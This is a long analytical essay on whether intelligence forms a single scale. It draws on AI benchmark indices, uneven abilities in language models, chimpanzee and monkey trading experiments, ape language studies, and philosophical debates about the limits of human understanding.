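A single scale could be useful without being the only correct one. If systems that did well on one test nearly always did well on the others, most reasonable ways of weighting the tests would give similar rankings. AI systems come much closer to this consistency across tests than animals do.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, tended to score higher on it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single score accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' results on standard tests, and three scores for about 97 per cent. For people,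 one score often accounts for around 40 per cent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, uses this pattern to build its Epoch Capabilities Index. Tests come and go, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few in common. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain how to link them. Each model gets a capability *C*, and each test gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which shows how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The predicted score is

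1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get half of it right. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius set his with the freezing and boiling points of water.

Epoch's figures put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in December 2024. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives that model a score of 167, the highest up to September 2026. On an invented test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts that GPT-4 would score 8 per cent, GPT-5 50 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 85 per cent.

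If the formula fits, the index is an interval scale. On any given test, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra then represent the same rise in the log-odds of success as 17 points elsewhere on the scale. The index has no true zero, so a score of 167 doesn't make a model 11 per cent more capable than one that scores 150. The index also assumes a single dimension, and a computer could fit the formula even to scores that depended on several. The factor analyses are therefore better evidence than the index that one dimension captures most of the differences.

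A model's general level does not explain all of the differences in scores. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second pattern, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models show it strongly. They do better than their general level would predict as agents, taking many steps on their own, and worse at vision and mathematics.

### Strong models with strange weaknesses

A general factor among AI models can exist alongside very uneven abilities. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it misses any weakness that all of them share. If every language model scored zero on a laundry-folding test, the test would not distinguish between them, and the general factor would look just as strong.

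Expertium (2025) described such weaknesses in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*. The pseudonymous author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could write computer code and text in dozens of languages. Expertium argues that no human childhood could produce a person with that mix of abilities.

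One reader of the post explained that a language model produces chunks of text called tokens, which don't correspond neatly to words, so counting words is about as natural for it as talking until they had said exactly 269 words beginning with T would be for a person. Another reader tried the task on a newer model, which got it right. A particular failure may therefore reflect the format of the task more than the model's intelligence, and it may soon disappear. Expertium replied that the unevenness would remain, and predicted systems that are superhuman at group theory but only moderately good at ordering pizza.

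The strongest models of 2026 are still better at some tasks than others. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that would challenge professional mathematicians. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the same model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve.

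That figure is for the foundation's standard software, which links a model to the games. With software that used OpenAI's own method of managing what stays in the model's input, the score was 99.9 per cent. The model's ranking depends on whether it had the ability all along or the extra software supplied it. A similar question arises about people, who do much better at long multiplication with a pencil.

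AI systems show a different kind of unevenness in research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a system can carry out every technical step of a project without producing research that specialists accept.

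The reader who had tried Expertium's word-count task on a newer model also defended the graphs. This reader argued that a single line would describe the change well enough, because AI would go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. So far, the transition seems to be taking longer. Chess programs passed the best human twenty years ago, but robots still fail at most household tasks. For at least twenty years, any single position for machines on the staircase has been too low for some abilities and too high for others.

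### Children and a horse

The general factor among language models also comes from a narrow population. Developers train most of these models on much the same text, with similar methods and designs. The models differ greatly in how much computing power went into them, and more computing power tends to improve performance on many tests at once. We would expect a strong general factor under those conditions, whatever the underlying abilities are like.

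If a hundred children aged four to ten took a reading test and ran a race, the older ones would read better and run faster. The two results would be so closely related that one number could summarise both, and that number would mostly reflect age. A horse would outrun every child but could not read a word, so its speed would place it far above the ten-year-olds and its reading below the four-year-olds. One number works for the children because growing up improves both abilities, but no such process connects the horse's speed with reading.

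Placing people on the AI index raises a similar problem. The index rates each test by how hard it is for AI, and the order of difficulty may be quite different for people. That would explain why the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to leave some tests out of its own index to keep average people below experts. With those tests included, the scale no longer measured the same thing in people as in machines.

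Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ. They write that solving IQ-style puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but at best it does so "in one species". A machine trained on such puzzles can score well without having the other abilities. Chimpanzees are even harder to compare because they cannot take written tests, so the Epoch index gives no estimate for them. The index can therefore show how far GPT-6 Astra is ahead of GPT-4, but not whether the gap between a person and GPT-6 Astra is larger or smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a person.

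### One mind far ahead without a scale

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they answer "No" and agree with the objection, which they link to Davis. But they say that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water". Machines might have limits and complications of their own and still do the same to us.

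*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody paper quoted in the newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, makes a similar reply. It argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "larger" might mean taller, heavier or greater in volume, and any machine will surely be larger on some measures and smaller on others. The argument fails because an ocean liner is larger than a human on all three.

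The parody refutes the claim that having many dimensions makes superiority impossible. But size is a favourable example, because its measures rise together when shape and materials stay the same. An object made ten times as tall then has a thousand times the volume and weight. No relation that simple connects the ability to prove theorems with the ability to load a dishwasher.

Both replies rely on dominance, the relation in which one mind is at least as good as another at everything compared and better at something. Dominance removes the need for weights, the main target of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's attack, but we still have to decide what to compare. Leike and Hutter proved that if the comparison covers every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates another. If two agents ever act differently, an environment could reward one of them forever from that point on and give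 the other nothing.

Legg and Hutter had already described a case in which a less intelligent player can do better. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a few rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but on the thirteenth round the man shoots anyone who says yes. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive.

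Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a list of abilities that leaves out odd tasks like this one. Leaving them out seems fair, since humans don't outperform chimpanzees at every imaginable task either. The list might contain whatever abilities help a mind get its way in the real world, such as science, engineering, persuasion and planning. MIRI chose its examples on this basis, expecting a self-improving machine to learn electrical engineering before impressionist painting. A machine could then be far ahead of humans in the listed abilities while painting badly. This claim is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest.

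The machine must also have no weakness on the list that cancels out its advantages. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some strengths as long as human and machine minds have different designs. The newsletter post replies that chimpanzees keep some strengths over humans too, and at some point that "stops mattering". Whether such strengths stop mattering depends on how the abilities work together. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each requiring a different ability, and fails if any stage fails. A machine that succeeds 99 per cent of the time at nine stages and 10 per cent at the last will complete the plan about 9 per cent of the time. A person who succeeds 80 per cent of the time at every stage will complete it about 11 per cent of the time.

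One bad stage cancels the machine's lead at the other nine. A reader of the newsletter makes this objection without numbers, arguing that a system attempting something very large will get stuck on something it does badly. The same reader adds that a system might cope by avoiding the tasks it is bad at, as people turn on a light before entering a dark room. It could also hire a person for the tenth stage. The objection succeeds only if the machine can neither avoid the task it is bad at nor hand it over to someone else.

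Dominance can also be slight, but a mind that "blows us out of the water" must lead by a lot. The evidence for large leads has to be judged separately for each ability, because the room above the best human varies. Chess left far more of it than checkers did. MIRI argues that speed could produce large leads in many areas at once. A group of artificial scientists that thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis had objected that speed only saves time, since a slower machine could eventually do the same work. MIRI replied that saving time was the worry. MIRI is right about this, because a rival that finishes a century of work in an hour has a real advantage even if we could do the same work over the next century. But speed would help much less with abilities that a machine lacks altogether.

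Finally, the comparison depends on whether people have AI to help them. A machine that outclasses a person working alone might not outclass people assisted by other AI systems, which is help chimpanzees never had. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on working with AI and controlling it. The machine might also be many systems rather than a single mind. In Kelly's example, industrial machines beat the human body only as a class, and Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business before any single AI outthinks them. A collection of specialised systems could be far ahead of us on everything that matters even if each had glaring weaknesses.

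## What chimpanzees grasp about trade, and what they do not

According to the barrier premise, no explanation would let a chimpanzee understand what humans do. Researchers can test parts of this premise on chimpanzees. Urban's skyscraper example is hard to turn into an experiment, but economics, another favourite example, is easier because an animal can trade and researchers can count what it gives up and what it gets.

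Kottke quotes Urban as saying that we cannot grasp a superintelligence "any more than a bumblebee can wrap its head around Keynesian Economics". John Maynard Keynes argued that, in the short run, total spending determines how much an economy produces and how many people have jobs. In a slump, a family makes itself safer by saving more, but if every family does so at once, shops sell less, people lose their jobs, and the families may end up with no more savings than before. Hardly anyone would expect a bumblebee to follow this, but we can't infer anything about chimpanzees from the comparison.

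In his 2015 TED talk, *What explains the rise of humans?*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that chimpanzees might swap a coconut for a banana, but that none would give up a banana for a worthless piece of paper. He later told the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2024) that money works among people because strangers who believe the same story about it can trust one another enough to trade. The experiments suggest nearly the opposite about chimpanzees. Chimpanzees will work for worthless discs that people exchange for food, but they hardly ever swap foods with one another.

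An animal that "understands economics" might use tokens to get food, change its behaviour when prices or supplies change, trade with others of its kind without prompting, or have a theory of how an economy works. Most human shoppers do the first three without the fourth, so an animal that buys grapes with tokens need not have a theory of buying.

### Poker chips for grapes

In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), the psychologist John Wolfe described teaching chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that gave out grapes. The animals then lifted a weighted handle to earn chips, much as they did to earn grapes. A white chip bought one grape, a blue chip bought two and a brass chip bought nothing, and the chimpanzees learned to choose the more valuable chips. They also worked for chips they could not spend until later.

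Chimpanzees can therefore learn that an object they cannot eat will get them food, but they may not think of it as money. *Chimpanzee Autarky* (Brosnan, Grady and colleagues, 2008) describes a habit that suggests they don't. Once chimpanzees have learned which token buys the better food, they hand over that token whether or not the better food is available. A person who understood money would keep a large banknote until there was something worth buying with it. The chimpanzees seem to have learned that one token goes with grapes, the better food, and to like the token for that reason. But they had far less practice with tokens than any adult human has had with money, so they might stop making this mistake after years of practice.

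### Cheaper jelly and stolen sunglasses

Chimpanzees respond to what they can get for a token. *Captive chimpanzee foraging in a social setting* describes two experiments in which groups of chimpanzees exchanged tokens for food. In one, they had learned to exchange tokens at one place, but switched to a second place when it began to give more per token. In the other, all the chimpanzees preferred grapes to carrots, but group mates often took the grape tokens from low-ranking animals. Some of those animals switched to carrot tokens, accepting a less preferred food that they could keep.

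The best-known experiment on prices used capuchin monkeys, which are only distant relatives of chimpanzees. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos gave a capuchin 12 tokens to spend on two foods, such as apple and jelly, at one piece per token. They then halved the price of one food and cut the budget to nine tokens. A monkey that had bought six pieces of each could still afford the same meal, with six tokens for the full-price food and three for the other. The monkeys bought more of the cheaper food, as economists expect of people.

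This alone is weak evidence of thought, because a monkey that always spent half its tokens on each food, without noticing the prices, would also have ended up with more of the cheaper one. Other tests in the same study are more revealing, because the capuchins shared a human bias. One experimenter showed them one piece of apple and sometimes added a second, while another showed them two and sometimes took one away. The capuchins preferred the first experimenter, although both gave the same amount on average.

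For *Supply and demand determine the market value of food providers in wild vervet monkeys* (2009), Cécile Fruteau and colleagues trained one low-ranking female in each of two groups in South Africa to open a container of apples that no other monkey could open. Her companions began to groom her more, relative to how much she groomed them. When the researchers let a second female open another container, the first one's advantage shrank. The monkeys could produce this shift just by grooming whoever had recently been useful, without knowing that a second provider had made the first less valuable.

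Long-tailed macaques in Bali trade without training from researchers. At the Uluwatu temple they steal hats, sandals, glasses and phones from visitors, and return them when the temple staff offer food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed these encounters over 273 days. Juveniles completed 72 per cent of their attempted trades and adults 92 per cent, which suggests that the monkeys learn to barter as they grow up. The staff tried to buy back 99 per cent of stolen electronic devices and wallets and 91 per cent of glasses, but only 8 per cent of empty containers. Adult monkeys tended to steal objects that the staff wanted.

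Glasses made up 11 per cent of the objects within the monkeys' reach and 39 per cent of those they tried to take. But glasses were also the easiest objects to steal, with 83 per cent of attempts succeeding. An experiment removed this advantage by offering glasses or a phone at one end of a tray and a hat or a shoe at the other. Five adults took the more valuable object 70 times out of 80, while five juveniles took it 45 times out of 80, which is close to chance.

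Adults also held out for more food when they had a more valuable object. Some of that difference may come from the people, who have more reason to keep raising their offer for a phone than for a hat. Even so, the adults have learned what people will trade food for, and they can do this without knowing why anyone wants a phone.

These monkeys show how little an animal has to understand to respond sensibly to prices. They are not evidence of what chimpanzees can do, since an ability in one species may be absent in another. But a chimpanzee that moves to a counter offering a better deal may understand no more about markets than a vervet does.

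### Apples that chimpanzees would not trade

A chimpanzee risks nothing by trading a token, because it cannot eat it. Barter is harder because the animal has to give up food. Brosnan and colleagues tested barter with 14 adult chimpanzees. Ten lived at a research centre in Bastrop, Texas, and had taken part in few cognitive studies. The other four, at Georgia State University, had taken part in many, and three of them had received language training since infancy.

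The Bastrop chimpanzees had just learned to exchange objects for food, but they did not immediately apply this to exchanging one food for another. When an experimenter offered them grapes in return for popcorn, a food they did not much like, they offered all sorts of nearby objects but rarely the popcorn. After more training, all ten could trade carrot for grapes. In the main test, each received 30 pieces of a food and could eat them or exchange them one for one. The Georgia chimpanzees did a similar test with other foods.

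| Group | Food in hand | Food on offer | Pieces traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastrop | Carrot | Grape | 93% |
| Bastrop | Cucumber | Grape | 52% |
| Bastrop | Apple | Grape | 2% |
| Georgia | Cucumber | Chocolate sweet | 96% |
| Georgia | Cucumber | Sweet potato | 68% |
| Georgia | Sweet potato | Chocolate sweet | 63% |

When the Bastrop chimpanzees could simply choose, they took grape over apple 79 per cent of the time. Surprisingly, they traded only about 12 of 600 pieces of apple for a grape and ate nearly all the rest. The same animals had just traded almost all their carrots, so they had not forgotten how to trade. They also never gave up a grape for a piece of apple, so they were not trading at random.

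Brosnan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that trade is risky. A chimpanzee that hands over food may get nothing back, so it should trade only when it expects to gain a lot. The second is that chimpanzees respect possession but not ownership. They usually leave food alone while another animal is holding it, but they don't recognise that animal's claim once it puts the food down. An animal that can keep only what it can carry has little chance to build up a stock to trade.

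The risk explanation fits the carrots and apples, but the experimenters never cheated, so the chimpanzees had no reason to distrust them. Self-control may matter as much. In the cucumber sessions, chimpanzees that began by eating were more likely to switch to trading than those that began by trading were to switch to eating, perhaps because the first bites were the hardest to resist. People who understand trade can also be reluctant to do it, so the chimpanzees' reluctance doesn't by itself show that they fail to understand it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had just received a mug wanted about twice as much money to part with it as other students would pay for one.

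Trade between chimpanzees is rarer still. Sarah Brosnan and colleagues call spontaneous exchange between them "almost unknown", although chimpanzees do return favours such as grooming and support in fights, which nobody can snatch away. In *Trading Behavior Between Conspecifics in Chimpanzees* (2009), Brosnan and Michael Beran gave language-trained chimpanzees tokens that were useful to a partner, so that both could gain by swapping. The chimpanzees traded well while an experimenter oversaw the exchanges, but traded less and less without one. Two orangutans, Dok and Bim, went further. Valérie Dufour and colleagues reported in *Calculated reciprocity after all* (2009) that the pair came to pass each other tokens that only the recipient could use.

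Trust seems to be part of what chimpanzees lack. For *Chimpanzees Trust Their Friends* (2016), Jan Engelmann and Esther Herrmann gave 15 chimpanzees at a Kenyan sanctuary a choice of two ropes. One always brought a less tasty food. The other sent better food to a partner, who could send some back or keep it all. The chimpanzees pulled the second rope more often when the partner was a friend. They could evidently take part in an exchange that depended on a partner's goodwill, if they knew the partner. Humans can also trade with strangers, with the help of contracts, courts and police. Without those protections, a chimpanzee may be right to eat its apple rather than trade it.

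Not every failure to trade is therefore a failure to understand. The failure with popcorn seems to have been a real misunderstanding at first, but more training corrected it. The failure with apples probably reflects appetite or caution. None of the trade experiments tested whether a chimpanzee has any idea why a grape costs one token instead of two, and it is hard to see how an experimenter could test that without language.

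### The unschooled reader of Keynes

A human who grew up without schools or writing would not understand Keynes either. Urban writes in Wait But Why that a hunter-gatherer who saw the modern world would think it "fictional magic". He means this as a lesson in humility, but the hunter-gatherer has the same kind of brain as an economist. If an untaught human and an untaught chimpanzee both fail to understand Keynes, we can't conclude from that alone that only the chimpanzee faces a barrier.

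The usual reply is that the human could learn. Someone might need to start with reading, arithmetic, wages and banks, but people whose parents could not read have become economists. The psychologist Alexander Luria saw the effect of a little schooling in villages in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. He told people that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers who had never been to school often answered that they had not been there and could not say. Those with a year or two of schooling usually said white.

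The first group may have thought it foolish or dishonest to speak about places they had not seen, while school had taught the others to answer such questions anyway. A visitor who had met only the first group might have concluded that they could not reason about such places. Whether they were unable or unwilling, their first answer was a poor guide to what the villagers could learn.

The barrier premise should be tested by what a chimpanzee understands after the best teaching anyone can devise, because what it works out alone may be much less. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues showed this in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024). They left a puzzle box with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia for three months. To get peanuts from it, a chimpanzee had to pull out a drawer, hold it open and drop in a wooden ball. None of them managed it. The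 researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill from those two.

Even Urban's bumblebees can learn from one another what they can't work out alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues built a box that a bee could open only by pushing two tabs in order, with no reward for the first. In colonies without a trained bee, no bee solved it in up to 24 days. Some bees that spent time with a trained one learned both steps.

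The chimpanzees and the bees in these experiments learned what to do from an animal that was already doing it, without any explanation. That kind of demonstration could not convey the effect of a million families saving at once, because nobody can point to a million families, or to the spending that would have happened if they had saved less. Explaining that effect requires a teacher who can talk about absent things and a pupil who can understand.

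### What apes learned from language lessons

Researchers have tried to teach chimpanzees sign language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe in 1966, and credited her with 132 signs after about four years. Herbert Terrace and colleagues repeated the attempt with a chimpanzee called Nim and reported discouraging results in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979). Nim learned about 125 signs and often used several in a row, but the average length of his utterances stayed below two signs. Children convey more as their sentences grow longer, whereas Nim's longer strings were mostly repetition. Film also showed that he was often copying what his teacher had just signed.

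Nim may have failed partly because of how he was taught. He had about 60 teachers in under four years, and many of his lessons were drills in a bare room. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh used a different method with Kanzi, a bonobo, a species as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. Kanzi had no lessons of his own, but began to use a keyboard of symbols after watching people try to teach his adoptive mother. In a test published in 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have learned by routine. He carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl.

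Symbols also changed what chimpanzees could do with food. In experiments by Sally Boysen and Gary Berntson in the 1990s, a chimpanzee pointed at one of two dishes of sweets. That dish went to another animal and she got the remaining one, so she would get more by pointing at the smaller amount. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger amount. When the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals that the animals already knew, the chimpanzees began pointing at the smaller number. They understood the rule well enough to use it, but could not do so with the sweets in front of them.

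Two other chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, learned a form of cooperation that comes close to trade. In a 1978 study by Savage-Rumbaugh, Duane Rumbaugh and Boysen, one of them could see food locked in a container, and the other had a set of tools. The first used a keyboard to ask for the right tool, the second handed it over, and they shared the food. When the researchers switched off the keyboard, the partner usually did not know which tool to hand over. People had trained both animals for each step, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that chimpanzees rarely trade unprompted. But it does show that chimpanzees can learn to do more than their lack of trade in the wild suggests.

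However, language training did not make the Georgia chimpanzees eager to barter. They still ate about a third of their sweet potatoes when they could have traded them for chocolate. Brosnan and colleagues conclude that the two groups behaved very similarly despite their different upbringings. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of training, since one group had only four animals and the groups were given different foods. Still, knowing many symbols does not automatically make an animal good at trading.

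How apes used their symbols matters more for the barrier premise than how many they learned. About 96 per cent of Kanzi's keyboard utterances were requests, mostly for food, games and outings. Apes in these projects named things, answered questions and sometimes referred to objects in another room. None is known to have followed, or asked for, an explanation of something whose causes were out of sight. Following the argument about saving requires at least that ability, because the pupil must suppose something that isn't true, apply it to people it has never met, and work out a result that none of them intended.

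The barrier premise is probably right about a theory of an economy. The evidence is that no ape has shown that it grasps one. That evidence comes from a few dozen apes at most, but people raised some of them from infancy and taught them for decades. A child with the same opportunities would have surpassed the most advanced of these apes before starting school. The premise is too strong for the rest of the list, because chimpanzees understand part of what humans do in a market. They can learn to buy with tokens and to go where a token buys more, and with help they can trade with one another.

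This partial success also complicates the reply to Urban that humans may already be past the only barrier. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, whereas human thinking is general enough to make sense of many kinds of mind. But a chimpanzee that can use the numeral 2 to stand for two sweets has some capacity for abstraction and still cannot follow Keynes, so people can't assume that their greater capacity is enough to understand everything.

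## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

The barrier premise is that no amount of teaching could make a chimpanzee understand a skyscraper or a recession. The repetition premise is that people would face the same barrier with a machine on a higher step. The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar comparison cautiously, writing that a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, so there could be "aspects of reality that are beyond the capacity of our brains". Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* reports that the physicist David Deutsch rejects this idea. He holds the universality claim, that humans can understand anything that can be understood, given enough time, memory and tools.

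Philosophers argued about whether human understanding has a ceiling long before Urban drew his staircase, and most of them were not thinking about machines. Some of their reasons for a ceiling don't depend on the comparison with chimpanzees, so they could support the repetition premise where that comparison is weak.

### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn thinks nothing in the idea of reality guarantees that humans can grasp everything real.

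He illustrates closure with an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, because it could never perceive one. But it could still notice things that atoms explain, such as water turning to ice, and it would then be permanently puzzled about why they happen. A closed mind therefore need not be as unaware of its limits as Urban suggests with his chimpanzee, which is not puzzled by the skyscraper.

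McGinn thinks humans are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. His argument has five steps:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, since the alternative is a miracle.
2. Introspection can't reveal this property, because it shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
3. Perception can't reveal it either, because the senses show us things in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain an experience.
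4. We can't infer it from what we perceive, because explaining physical observations only ever requires more physical concepts.
5. We have no other way to form the concept, so the explanation is closed to us.

The third step depends on McGinn's challenge to imagine something we could see in a brain that would remove the mystery, which he expects us to fail. But people once had no idea what could make matter alive, and biologists later found out. Arias Domínguez (2019) notes in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* that McGinn himself acknowledges that his thesis offers an intuition rather than a proper argument.

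Even if McGinn is right about the limit on human understanding, it would not support the staircase analogy. He says that much greater general intelligence would not help our descendants explain consciousness if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. A mind that succeeded would have to think about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on the senses. McGinn leaves open whether any possible mind could do this, so a superintelligence might be as baffled by consciousness as we are.

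McGinn also gives a counterexample to the idea that a rational mind can acquire every concept. People cannot form the concept of what echolocation is like for a bat, and someone born blind cannot form the concept of seeing red. These concepts are simple, so more memory would not help. This counts against the strongest form of the universality claim. But a person born blind can learn optics and understand why drivers stop at a red light. Likewise, we might never know what it is like to be a machine, if it is like anything, and still understand what the machine is doing.

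### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Chomsky's rats

Thomas Nagel offered a comparison closer to our own case in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, and imagined a whole species like them. We could translate the species' language into part of ours. Gödel's theorem would still be true even if we did not exist to tell them what they were missing. Nagel then imagined beings who are to us as we are to this species.

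Nagel's people, who have the minds of nine-year-olds, are a better analogy than the chimpanzee because they can ask questions and follow some of the answers. If their understanding still has a ceiling, language is not enough to remove one. The weakness is that Nagel stipulates the ceiling. Nobody knows what such a species would understand after ten thousand years of keeping notes. A possible case was enough for Nagel to oppose the view that reality cannot extend beyond what we can conceive, but it is not enough to support the repetition premise.

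The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks biology makes a human ceiling almost certain. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of such limits a "truism". The genes that let us grow arms also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects that whatever equips our minds to form some theories likewise prevents them from forming others. Rats cannot learn a maze in which the correct turns depend on prime numbers, however long they train. He adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and a "differently structured intelligence" might find our mysteries easy.

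The structures Chomsky describes don't place species on a staircase, since the ant is ahead of us in one respect and far behind in others. There is also an exception to his inference that a structure that gives a mind its scope must also limit it. A computer's circuits are fixed, and building them one way rules out building them another, yet they can run any program that fits in memory. A fixed biological endowment might similarly limit how people think without limiting what they can eventually work out. Biology gives us good reason to expect limits of some kind, but not to expect that they would keep us from understanding something a machine would know.

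Chomsky's main historical example is gravity. Galileo and Descartes thought that understanding something meant seeing how a craftsman could build it from parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space without contact, which Newton himself called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly lowered their aims from finding the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it.

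*The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020), a blog post, replies that Einstein removed the absurdity. In general relativity, matter warps the space and time around it, and the effect spreads at the speed of light, so nothing acts at a distance. On this view, gravity was a temporary roadblock. Physicists did get past the problem that had defeated Newton, but no craftsman could build curved spacetime from levers and gears. Chomsky could therefore answer that physicists found a better theory without regaining the kind of understanding Galileo wanted. Much of this disagreement is about what "understand" means.

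### Wolpert's missing question

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute is more interested in questions that people can't ask than in the ones McGinn and Chomsky discuss, which people can. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no theory of physics, or even any notion of a question. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require some other tool of thought, as basic as the question, that human brains can never have. If so, we would presumably be as unaware of what we lacked as Urban's chimpanzee is.

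One of Wolpert's arguments is that brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors only the abilities they needed to survive. We would therefore lack any ability that a complete science requires but that was useless on the savanna. Wolpert recognises that people have gone far beyond what survival required, and suggests that tools and culture made this possible by reinforcing each other. But he doubts that they have done more than enlarge the abilities we already had.

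He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. No other species that has lived on Earth could fully understand reality, since none could follow even our science. Under Laplace's law of succession, if all *n* cases so far have been the same, the probability that the next one will be too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If there have been a billion other species, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion.

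But the same calculation gives absurd results for things we can check. No other species writes, so it would also put the chance that humans write at one in a billion. The calculation works only when we have no reason to think the next case is special, and we have reason to think humans are.

Wolpert's argument about language is harder to dismiss. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, and so does human speech. He thinks it would be remarkable luck if a form that people developed for talking to each other could also express all of reality. People are impressed by how much mathematics captures, but an ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might be equally impressed by those. He concedes that his essay is also a string of symbols, so by its own argument it may leave out something that would overturn it. But mathematicians trust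 their theorems even though they cannot prove that mathematics is free of contradictions, and he thinks readers can treat his argument the same way.

That is a fair defence, but the argument gives little support to the repetition premise. Digital computers also work with finite strings of symbols. A superintelligence running on computer chips would have the same limit, unless someone could build the more powerful kinds of computer that Wolpert discusses, which work with infinite strings or finish infinitely many steps. If working with finite strings limits what humans can understand, it probably limits the machine in the same way.

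### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch answers Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He asks what Rees means by the capacity of our brains. If it is speed and memory, computers can make up the shortage, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that another intelligence could understand something we never could, even with such help, Deutsch thinks he is treating part of the world as inexplicable, which is little better than believing in the supernatural. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

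1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. It can therefore simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in the brain of an alien or the circuits of an AI.
3. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step, so people are universal in the same sense.
4. The only differences in computing ability between people and other minds are speed and memory, which people can add.
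5. People can also create explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This ability is all or nothing, so a mind that has it can reach any explanation there is.
6. People can therefore understand whatever any other mind can.

The second step depends on both the first step and a claim about physics. In an article quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says this claim was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation.

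For the fifth step, he points to other systems that became universal all at once. An alphabet may have begun as a small convenience, but it can write every word in the language, including words nobody has invented yet, whereas a script with one sign for each word can write only the words that have signs. Fourmilab, a website that reviewed the book, describes the human brain as a "phase transition", like water turning to ice. If Deutsch is right, no further transition of this kind can happen. *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, the Christian Transhumanist Association's summary of an interview with him, lists among its conclusions that there is no categorical difference between humans and a superintelligent AI.

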